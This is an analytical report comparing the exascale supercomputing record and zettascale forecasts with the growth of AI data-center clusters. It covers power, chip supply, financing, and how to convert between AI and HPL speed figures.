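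Real programs have done much better than HPCG would suggest. *Experiences Readying Applications for Exascale* (2023) reports that many ran 5 to 7 times as fast on Frontier as on Summit, while the gain on HPL was 7.4-fold. The *Frontier* paper lists six programs that beat their target of a fourfold gain, with gains of 4.6 to 20 times. Cholla, an astrophysics program, had the largest gain, but a factor of 4 to 5 of it came from better algorithms. These results probably overstate the improvement due to the machine, since the list includes only programs that met the target and special teams had spent years preparing them.

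The department also requested 300 petaflop/s on a program other than HPL. Loh and colleagues report that a program for finding connections in medical literature sustained more than one exaflop/s, but they don't give the number format, so this may not be an FP64 speed.

Researchers disagree about how much the missing memory matters. Matsuoka and colleagues argue that much of the demand for memory is a habit from when it was abundant. Many programs can work on a small part of their data at a time, or recalculate results instead of storing them. But this saves memory by doing more arithmetic, and it doesn't help a program like HPCG, which is already short of bandwidth.

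Kogge and Dally conclude that Frontier achieved the exascale goals for programs dominated by arithmetic, but not for those that depend on memory or bandwidth. This seems fair, and it means that the 2022 date applies to the easier part of what the panel had meant by exascale.

### Forecasts for zettascale

Forecasts for the next thousandfold speedup differ mostly in which milestone they use. Matsuoka and colleagues distinguish three. A "zettaop" machine has a theoretical peak of 10^21 operations per second in any number format. A "zettaflop" machine reaches that speed in FP64 on HPL, and a "zettascale" machine sustains it in FP64 on a scientific program. Semiconductor Engineering's *Supercomputing Efficiency Lags Performance Gains* extrapolates the trends in HPL speed and efficiency since Roadrunner.

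| Forecast | What it counts | Date | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, as Matsuoka and colleagues interpret it | FP64 | by 2032 | 50 to 100 MW |
| Matsuoka and colleagues | peak speed in short formats | 2032 | 50 MW |
| Kogge and Dally | FP64 on HPL | not feasible by 2036 | 2,000 to 3,000 MW for arithmetic alone |
| Matsuoka and colleagues | FP64 on HPL | 2037 | 200 MW |
| Matsuoka and colleagues | FP64 on a scientific program | 2038 | – |
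| Semiconductor Engineering | FP64 on HPL | about 2038 | about 200 MW |

AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, and Chinese researchers led by Liao Xiangke have forecast zettascale for about 2035. According to The Next Platform, Su expects slower gains in efficiency because Moore's law has slowed and the circuits that move data between chips do not improve as fast as those that calculate. The energy needed to move each bit has fallen largely because data travels shorter distances, which is hard to repeat across a machine the size of a building.

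Kogge and Dally's estimate is the simplest. They expect the energy of a 64-bit operation to fall from about 10 pJ to 2 or 3 pJ by 2036, so the arithmetic in a zettaflop/s machine would need

10^21 × (2 to 3) × 10^-12 joules = 2 to 3 gigawatts

Memory, network and leakage would add to that. If the figure is for a fused multiply-add, which the TOP500 counts as two operations, the result falls to between 1 and 1.5 gigawatts.

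Either way, it contradicts the forecasts of 200 megawatts. A zettaflop/s on 200 megawatts leaves 0.2 pJ per operation for the whole machine, a tenth of Kogge and Dally's lower figure for arithmetic alone. Matsuoka and colleagues find the same problem with Intel's claim. Starting from Frontier's peak speed, they calculate that a zettaflop/s on 100 megawatts would need a 125-fold gain in efficiency, but the chip industry's roadmap projects about a fivefold gain by 2034. They make up the remaining factor of 25 in speed with five times as many transistors on each chip and five times as many nodes, which brings the power to 2.5 gigawatts.

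Their own date of 2037 therefore relies on improvements that the roadmap doesn't include, and they describe it as optimistic. Meeting it would require 5,000 GF/W, while JUPITER, the most efficient exascale machine, reaches 63 GF/W. Efficiency would have to grow by a factor of about 1.5 a year until 2037, but for exascale machines it has grown by a factor of 1.04 a year since 2022. At JUPITER's efficiency, a zettaflop/s would take almost 16 gigawatts. Speed is also behind schedule. If the HPL record keeps growing at its average rate since 2018, a factor of 1.41 a year, it will pass a zettaflop/s in 2044.

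A zettaop/s in short formats is much closer. According to Matsuoka and colleagues, 16-bit arithmetic units deliver 8 times as many operations per watt as 64-bit ones, and 3-bit numbers might bring another factor of 5. Starting from Frontier's 50 GF/W or so,

50 × 8 × 5 = 2,000 billion operations per second per watt

A zettaop/s on 50 megawatts requires 20 trillion operations per second per watt, so chips would have to become ten times more efficient between 2022 and 2032. This is a demanding rate, but far lower than FP64 would require. Kothe, who led the Exascale Computing Project, asked in 2023 whether "8-bit Zettascale before 2030" might come next. TOP500 ranks El Capitan first on the mixed-precision version of HPL with 16.7 exaflop/s, and that record would have to rise 60-fold to reach 10^21 flop/s.

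Kogge and Dally propose dropping the HPL target and instead making important programs a thousand times as capable within the same space. They would do this with circuits designed for particular tasks, direct support for sparse data, and AI models that replace parts of a simulation. They cite a chip for analyzing genetic data that achieved a 15,000-fold gain.

Matsuoka and colleagues doubt that supercomputers can rely on many kinds of specialized circuit. Processors account for more than half of a machine's price, so a circuit that only a few programs use wastes a lot of money. Keeping thousands of nodes equally busy is also hard when each contains several kinds of accelerator, and scientific computing is too small a market to pay for rewriting software for each one. In their view, GPUs succeeded mainly because their high memory bandwidth helps most scientific programs, and GPUs have since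 become more general. The large gains that Kogge and Dally hope for may therefore be available to a few heavily used programs but much harder to achieve on a machine that has to serve hundreds.

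## What the exascale record implies for projections of AI clusters

The largest AI clusters are growing faster than the top of the TOP500 did over any long period, and researchers have extrapolated their growth to 2030 by much the same method that Hans Meuer used for exascale. About half of the growth comes from putting more chips into each cluster. TOP500 growth slowed when buyers nearly stopped doing this. It is unclear how long AI companies can keep adding chips, but they have far more money and electricity than the national laboratories had.

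### Counting AI clusters

AI clusters have no equivalent of the TOP500, because most owners run no common test and publish little. To compile a list for *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues searched the web for terms such as "GPU cluster", covering January 2019 to early 2025 in 12-day windows. They used the language model GPT-4o to extract cluster names and chip counts from more than 20,000 pages, yielding about 2,500 candidates. They then checked these by hand and added systems from other sources, including TOP500 entries with many accelerators.

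To qualify for the dataset, a system had to occupy a single campus, use chips suited to training large AI models, and have at least 1 percent of the speed of the leading AI system of its day. The dataset has 726 systems, 501 of them from 2019 or later. The growth rates come from only the 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started running.

For most systems, the researchers estimated power and cost from the chips. Colossus, which the company xAI built in Memphis, had 200,000 Nvidia chips in March 2025, each with a maximum power of about 700 watts. Multiplying by 2.03 for the rest of the computing equipment and by 1.10 for cooling and power conversion gives

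200,000 × 700 watts × 2.03 × 1.10 ≈ 313 megawatts

Owners had reported a power figure for only 15 percent of the systems. The cost estimates are even rougher, with a 90 percent range from about a third to three times the estimate.

Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset covers 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI cluster capacity. It includes 43 percent of Meta's capacity, 20 percent of Microsoft's, none of Apple's, and less than 4 percent of Google's own AI chips (TPUs). These gaps could distort the estimated growth rate, because they may have varied from year to year or included the largest systems. In the dataset, the leading cluster in June 2024 was one of Meta's, with 24,576 chips. Epoch AI, the research group that maintains the dataset, later estimated that a Google site in Papillion, Nebraska, had the capacity of 80,000 of the same chips by that August.

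### The trend and the projection for 2030

To project the leading cluster of 2030, Pilz and colleagues started from Colossus and multiplied each of its figures by the growth factor they had measured.

| | Annual growth factor | Colossus, March 2025 | Projection, June 2028 | Projection, June 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic | 2.5 | 2 × 10^20 flop/s | 3 × 10^21 flop/s | 2 × 10^22 flop/s |
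| AI chips | 1.6 | 200,000 | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Power, with cooling | 2.0 | 300 MW | 2 GW | 9 GW |
| Hardware cost (2025 dollars) | 1.9 | $7 billion | $50 billion | $200 billion |

They call the method simplistic and the results rough. The 90 percent range for the growth in speed, a factor of 2.4 to 2.7 a year, is narrow, but it describes only how well a straight line fits the 57 systems. Like the least-squares lines through the TOP500, it doesn't allow for a change in the growth rate.

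The record holder's speed grew much less evenly than the trend suggests. Summit led in June 2019, and Meta's cluster, which led in June 2024, was seven times as fast. That is growth by a factor of 1.48 a year, barely faster than the TOP500. Nine months later, Colossus was eight times as fast as Meta's cluster. The Google site in Nebraska suggests that the real jump was less abrupt, but a forecaster who had followed only the record in this dataset would have made very different projections in 2024 and 2025.

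The kind of buyer also changed during these years. Government science machines, namely Summit, China's OceanLight and Frontier, led the dataset until 2023. Speed grew by a factor of 2.7 a year among the leading company systems and 1.9 among the public ones, and companies' share of the total rose from 40 to 80 percent. The fitted line therefore includes a one-time catch-up by companies. Pilz and colleagues left several large systems from 2017 and 2018 that were well above the trend out of the fit because they had too little data for those years. They say that including these systems would probably have lowered the growth in chip count.

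For comparison, Pilz and colleagues cite growth by a factor of 1.45 a year for the fastest TOP500 machine between 1994 and 2023. That roughly matches the pace since 2018 but is too low for the whole period. The top machine's performance rose from 59.7 gigaflop/s on the first list to 1.1 exaflop/s with Frontier in June 2022, a factor of 1.78 a year.

### The largest AI sites in late 2026

Epoch AI now tracks whole data centers, using satellite images, building permits and company statements. It expresses their capacity in H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines this unit by dividing a chip's maximum number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI listed these sites as the largest by power:

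| Site | Owner | Power for computing equipment | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

The ranking changes quickly. In early November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still listed New Carlisle first and Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts.

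The 99 sites in the database have 15.7 gigawatts of computing equipment, or 20.4 gigawatts with cooling and other overhead, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. They normally draw 60 to 80 percent of their capacity. In September, when the database had 86 sites, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put its coverage at 44 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. According to Epoch AI, about 16 million H100 equivalents were in operation worldwide at the end of 2025, out of some 20 million sold. Epoch AI also found that the capacity of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, after growing even faster in 2023.

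The 2025 projection has been too low so far. It reaches the capacity of Colossus 2 in about May 2027, roughly half a year after Colossus 2 reached it, and its projection for power was further behind. Since August 2024, the record for a single site's computing capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year, though the true factor could be between about 2.3 and 5.1 because of errors in the underlying estimates.

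One zettascale forecast has partly come true early, if a whole campus counts as one machine. Satoshi Matsuoka and colleagues expected a "zettaop" machine, with a peak of 10^21 operations per second in any number format, in 2032 on 50 megawatts. Reaching that peak would take about 505,000 H100s, each performing 1.979 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second. Amazon's New Carlisle campus passed that level in March 2026, six years early, but with 910 megawatts of equipment, about 18 times the forecast power.

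### Converting between AI speeds and HPL speeds

None of these speeds are directly comparable with TOP500 scores. Pilz and colleagues add up every chip's advertised maximum speed in 16-bit arithmetic, while TOP500 scores are measured speeds in 64-bit arithmetic. Owners submit their own TOP500 results, but most figures for AI clusters are outsiders' estimates. Epoch AI often infers a site's power from the cooling equipment visible on its roofs, and expects these estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time.

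El Capitan, the fastest US machine on the TOP500, appears in both kinds of data, so its figures can show how much they differ. The June list from TOP500 (2026) gives its FP64 figures. Pilz and colleagues put its speed at 22 percent of that of Colossus, which works out to about 44 exaflop/s for El Capitan.

| Way of counting | El Capitan's speed |
|---|---|
| 64-bit, measured on HPL | 1.81 exaflop/s |
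| 64-bit, theoretical maximum | 2.82 exaflop/s |
| Mixed precision, measured on HPL-MxP | 16.7 exaflop/s |
| 16-bit, theoretical maximum | about 44 exaflop/s |

Going from measured to maximum speed in 64-bit arithmetic multiplies the figure by 1.6. Changing the number format multiplies it by another 15 or so. Together they make the AI figure 24 times the HPL score for the same machine:

1.81 × 1.56 × 15.5 ≈ 44

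El Capitan's mixed-precision score is 38 percent of its 16-bit maximum. AI training programs also fall well short of their hardware's maximum, and Pilz and colleagues assume that they reach 40 percent.

The factor of 24 applies only to El Capitan. The ratio of measured HPL-MxP speed to measured HPL speed also varies by machine. It is 9.2 for El Capitan, 3.6 for LineShine, which has no accelerators, and 24 for SoftBank's CHIE-4. Pilz and colleagues note that Microsoft's Eagle is only 1.3 times as fast as Japan's Fugaku on HPL but nearly 7 times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, because Fugaku has no chips designed for short number formats.

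To estimate what Colossus 2 might do on HPL, one can start from Eagle, which uses H100s. Its 8-bit maximum of 2.9 × 10^19 operations per second corresponds to about 14,650 H100 equivalents, and it reaches 561 petaflop/s on HPL, so each equivalent contributes 38 teraflop/s. At that rate Colossus 2 would reach

1,475,000 × 38 × 10^12 ≈ 5.6 × 10^19 flop/s

or 56 exaflop/s. This is an upper estimate, since it assumes no further loss from coordinating a hundred times as many chips. Newer chips also devote less of their area to 64-bit arithmetic. CHIE-4 uses Nvidia's later B200, and if it reaches the same 38 percent of its 16-bit maximum as El Capitan, each equivalent gives only about 15 teraflop/s on HPL. Colossus 2 would then reach 23 exaflop/s. With chips that have almost no 64-bit circuits, it would barely register.

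LineShine runs at 2.2 exaflop/s, whereas the TOP500's pre-2008 growth rate would have led to 154 exaflop/s by now. Even the upper estimate for Colossus 2 is about a third of that, though the site has 30 times LineShine's electrical power. Sustaining the old trend in 64-bit computing had therefore become unaffordable even for the best-funded buyers, at least on a single site.

### Chip count and speed per chip

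Erich Strohmaier and colleagues explained the slowdown at the bottom of the TOP500 by separating the number of processors in a machine from the speed of each. Forecasters can do the same for AI clusters.

| Annual growth factor | TOP500 until 2008 | TOP500 after 2008 | AI clusters, 2019 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sockets or chips per machine | 1.29 | 1.07 | 1.6 |
| Speed per socket or chip | 1.45 | 1.45 | 1.6 |
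| Product of the two | 1.87 | 1.55 | 2.56 |
| Share of growth from more sockets or chips | 41% | 15% | 50% |

The shares compare the factors' logarithms because the factors multiply. The growth of AI clusters depends on larger purchases even more than the growth of the TOP500 did before 2008, so it would slow more if purchases stopped growing.

A thousandfold gain would take 7.5 years at the measured growth factor of 2.5 a year, and 14.7 years at a factor of 1.6, which assumes that chips improve but their number doesn't grow. Each time is log(1000) divided by the logarithm of the annual factor.

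Assuming a fixed number of chips is generous, because newer chips also draw more power and cost more. A company that ran out of power would have to rely on gains in energy efficiency, which Pilz and colleagues found to improve by a factor of 1.34 a year. A company with a fixed budget would have to rely on gains in speed per dollar, which improved by a factor of 1.32 a year (2.5 for speed divided by 1.9 for cost).

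| Case | Annual growth factor | Thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Single-site record since August 2024 | 3.3 | 5.8 years |
| Trend from 2019 to 2025 | 2.5 | 7.5 years |
| Chip count grows by 1.07 a year, like TOP500 sockets after 2008 | 1.71 | 12.9 years |
| Chip count stays fixed | 1.6 | 14.7 years |
| Power stays fixed | 1.34 | 23.6 years |
| Hardware budget stays fixed | 1.32 | about 25 years |

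Chip speed might not keep growing by a factor of 1.6 a year either. Across AI chips in general, 16-bit speed improved by a factor of 1.38 a year. Pilz and colleagues think the leading clusters did better because their owners buy the best chips available. If chips in the leading clusters improved only as fast as AI chips in general, a cluster with a fixed number of chips would take 21 years to become a thousand times faster.

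Each of these cases assumes that one quantity suddenly stops growing, which is unlikely. They also treat the factors as independent. A company short of power would choose more efficient chips, perhaps at a higher price, and chipmakers would design for that customer. The factors for fixed power and fixed budgets may therefore be somewhat too low.

### For and against the comparison with exascale

The growth of AI clusters depends heavily on rising power use, as the growth of the TOP500 record once did. Epoch AI estimates that the record for power at a single site has grown by a factor of 2.3 a year since mid-2024. Computing capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year, so power accounts for about 70 percent of the recent growth and more efficient hardware for the rest. Power accounted for 58 percent of the growth in the TOP500 record between 2008 and 2013, and growth slowed once power stopped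 rising.

Growth of this kind looks smooth until the buyers reach a limit, so the trend line doesn't show in advance that a slowdown is coming. The national laboratories postponed their slowdown for some years by saving up for larger machines. AI developers may be able to postpone theirs for a while by using a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used fewer than 4 million of the 16 million H100 equivalents operating at the end of 2025. If the three companies used all of them, the fourfold gain would sustain growth of 2.5 times a year for only 18 months.

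On the other hand, a government department chose the 20-megawatt limit because of its own running costs, not because physics or the electricity supply required it, and later let the figure rise. Colossus 2 already has 62 times as much power as the original limit allowed. A public laboratory gets no more money when its computer proves useful, whereas an AI company can sell what its cluster produces and borrow against future sales. Pilz and colleagues describe a loop in which investment pays for better infrastructure, which leads to more capable AI, more users and further investment.

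Exascale also depended on a handful of public projects, and a canceled Intel chip could set one of them back by years. By contrast, five companies have held the record for the largest AI site by computing capacity since August 2024, so a delay at one of them sets the record back only a few months. The hardware that AI companies buy is also still improving in energy efficiency by roughly 40 percent a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, while the best exascale machines have improved by only 4 percent a year on HPL since 2022. Chipmakers now design mainly for low-precision number formats, which probably explains much of the difference.

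These points show only that AI companies' limits are much higher than 20 megawatts and can move. To keep paying for clusters whose cost grows by a factor of 1.9 a year, companies need their revenue, or lenders' confidence in it, to grow about as fast. The TOP500's slowdown came early and lasted because the public budgets behind it were fairly flat. It is a good guide to what happens to speed once spending levels off, but it can't be used to predict when that will happen in an industry whose spending is still rising steeply.

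### Power and grid connections

Pilz and colleagues expected power to become the main constraint. Nine gigawatts is the output of about nine nuclear reactors, and no industrial site uses that much. In 2025, Epoch AI also published an argument that growth would slow because larger sites take longer to build. Its example was Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana, a site of more than 1.5 gigawatts projected for late 2029 or 2030, after four to five years of work.

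Construction has gone faster than that argument assumed. Epoch AI's November ranking has Hyperion reaching 1,632 megawatts in 2028. When Epoch AI introduced the data center database, it expected Colossus 2 to have 1.4 million H100 equivalents in 2026, which is 5 percent below the latest figure. Some sites have fallen behind schedule, however. Quartz (2026) reported that Epoch AI expected five sites to reach a gigawatt during the year. By the end of November, two had reached it counting only computing equipment, and a third, Abilene, had reached it if cooling is included.

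For the next two years, such plans are better evidence than a trend line, just as the exascale forecasts improved once laboratories had placed their orders. The plans don't all point the same way:

- **Computing capacity.** Epoch AI expects no site much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Capacity then returns to the trend, with 3.7 million H100 equivalents at Hyperion in January 2028.
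- **Power.** The largest planned site, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, would have 2,263 megawatts in the spring of 2028. That is about half of what the trend since 2024 predicts. A line with a bend in it fits the past and planned records better, with growth slowing to a factor of 1.5 a year. Epoch AI considers this weak evidence, since the part after the bend rests on five planned sites.

Whether power is falling behind depends on the trend chosen, as it did for the TOP500. Fairwater's power is well below a line through the records since 2024, but it exceeds the 2 gigawatts that Pilz and colleagues projected for June 2028. They also projected 20 million H100 equivalents for June 2030, which would require capacity to grow from Hyperion's planned level by a factor of only 2.0 a year. If power stopped growing in January 2028, efficiency gains alone would raise the record to about 7.5 million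 by June 2030. If capacity kept growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, the record would reach 34 million.

The International Energy Agency is more cautious about the total. According to Asianet Newsable's report on its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026, the agency projects that data centers will double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities accounting for about three quarters of the increase. It names delayed grid connections and shortages of power equipment among the limits. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can now support, and the agency doesn't expect all of them to go ahead.

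A doubling over about five years means growth by a factor of 1.15 a year, compared with 2.3 for the largest site. Both rates can hold for a time because the largest site is a small part of the total. A 9-gigawatt site running at 60 to 80 percent of capacity would use 47 to 63 terawatt-hours a year, or 13 to 17 percent of the increase the agency expects from AI worldwide. One company would have to secure that share for a single campus. Such a site is compatible with the agency's scenario, but the scenario makes several smaller sites more likely.

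Companies can also avoid the limit on any one grid connection by training a model across several sites. Pilz and colleagues cite reports that Google did this for Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI says that clusters spanning several campuses are uncommon and have so far been smaller than the largest single sites. If they become common, the size of the largest single site will no longer show how much computing power a developer can apply to one model, and that amount could keep growing after the largest site's size has levelled off.

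### Chips, packaging and memory

Chip supply looks like a lesser obstacle for any single cluster. Pilz and colleagues estimate that factories will produce between 7.4 million and 144 million AI chips a year by 2030, so a cluster of 2 million would use 1 to 27 percent of a year's output. Recent shipments support this. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with the capacity of 2 million H100s. That quarter's shipments exceed everything installed at Colossus 2.

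The industry as a whole has less room to expand. The International Energy Agency also lists chip packaging and memory among the shortages holding back data centers. In packaging, a manufacturer mounts computing chips and stacks of fast memory side by side and connects them, as AMD did for Frontier. Making more computing chips doesn't help unless packaging and memory production expand too. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a major upgrade to an existing chip factory would take about two years.

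A shortage of this kind limits the number of chips sold worldwide. Because the richest buyers can outbid the others, it should slow growth in total sales and in smaller customers' purchases before it slows growth in the record cluster size. Sales have grown by a factor of 2.5 a year, which suggests that the shortages have not yet stopped expansion, though sales might have grown faster without them.

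### Money

Leading AI clusters now cost far more than any government has paid for a supercomputer. Pilz and colleagues put Frontier and El Capitan at $600 million each in 2025 dollars, and Colossus at $7 billion. The cluster they project for 2030 would need $200 billion of hardware and about $90 billion for the building and its electrical equipment. That total may be too low, since The Information cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion. At that rate, the cluster's 9 gigawatts would cost up to $450 billion.

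Large technology companies paid for the early growth mostly out of their own income, but their spending is catching up with that income. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Any growth beyond that point has to be funded by savings, loans or new investors. In a July 2026 article, *The AI Boom Is Becoming a Credit Bet*, Morgan Bazilian of the Payne Institute writes that funding has moved from venture investors to a much wider set of lenders and markets. He considers it unresolved whether data centers will be busy enough, earn enough cash and get their power connections in time to justify the debt.

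Observers disagree about how soon financing will limit AI clusters. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), which uses Anthropic as a test case, concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, although leading developers plan projects that cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than their profits. The Information argues that capital is already the main bottleneck. Its article accompanied a panel with executives of three companies that rent out AI chips and depend heavily on borrowing, so their experience may not apply to Microsoft or Google.

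The size of the US economy ultimately limits spending on AI clusters. Investment in data centers, computing hardware and networks amounted to 1.4 percent of US output in the first quarter of 2026, twice its share before the AI boom. If all of this investment grew as fast as the cost of the leading clusters, by a factor of 1.9 a year, it would reach about 18 percent of today's output by early 2030, which is implausible for one kind of equipment. Spending on the largest cluster can grow faster than total investment for some years by taking a larger share of it, but not indefinitely. Money is therefore the present limit that most resembles the exascale case, although the sums are hundreds of times larger.

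### The TOP500 as an indicator

The TOP500's organizers also see growth moving to AI data centers. 翁 points out that the number of new systems hit a record low in November 2026, when demand for computing hardware was at a record high.

AI companies have little reason to submit results. An HPL run takes a cluster and its engineers away from paid work, and Pilz and colleagues add that competitors could learn the system's size from its score. *The supercomputer race no longer means what it used to* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) calls running HPL on private clusters a distraction. Eagle, which has fewer than 15,000 H100s, remains an exception.

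The hardware that does reach the list is small by comparison. The Next Platform counted 45 new machines on the November 2025 list, with a combined theoretical maximum of 1.48 exaflop/s. About 22,000 H100s would provide the same 64-bit speed, which is 1.5 percent of Colossus 2's size in H100 equivalents.

The same conversion gives a rough estimate of the computing power the list leaves out. At 15 to 38 teraflop/s each, the 16 million H100 equivalents operating at the end of 2025 would reach between 250 and 610 exaflop/s on HPL. The sum of all 500 listed machines is 19.57 exaflop/s. If that sum had kept growing by a factor of 1.85 a year, as it did from 1993 to 2009, it would now be about 1,000 exaflop/s. Adding the AI clusters brings the total to roughly 270 to 630 exaflop/s, which is between a quarter and three fifths of the old trend and much closer to it than the list alone. The estimate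 for the clusters is probably too high, because TPUs and some of the newest Nvidia chips have little or no 64-bit hardware, although it also leaves out chips installed during 2026. Even so, it shows that the slow growth of the list is a poor guide to the growth of computing as a whole.

The TOP500 still works as a record of large scientific machines, most of which belong to public institutions that want a ranking and need 64-bit arithmetic. Until about 2020 it could also serve as a record of the largest computers of any kind, because Summit led both the TOP500 and the AI dataset. A forecaster who assumed that AI clusters would grow at the list's rate since 2018, a factor of 1.41 a year, would have missed most of their growth.

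The AI datasets can't fully take over that role because they have no common test. Their figures start from manufacturers' specifications, which the TOP500's founders refused to rely on, multiplied by chip counts that outsiders often have to estimate. The growth since 2019 is far too large to be explained by errors in these inputs, but such errors could account for the difference between growth by a factor of 2.3 a year and 3.3 a year, a difference that compounds to a factor of six over five years.
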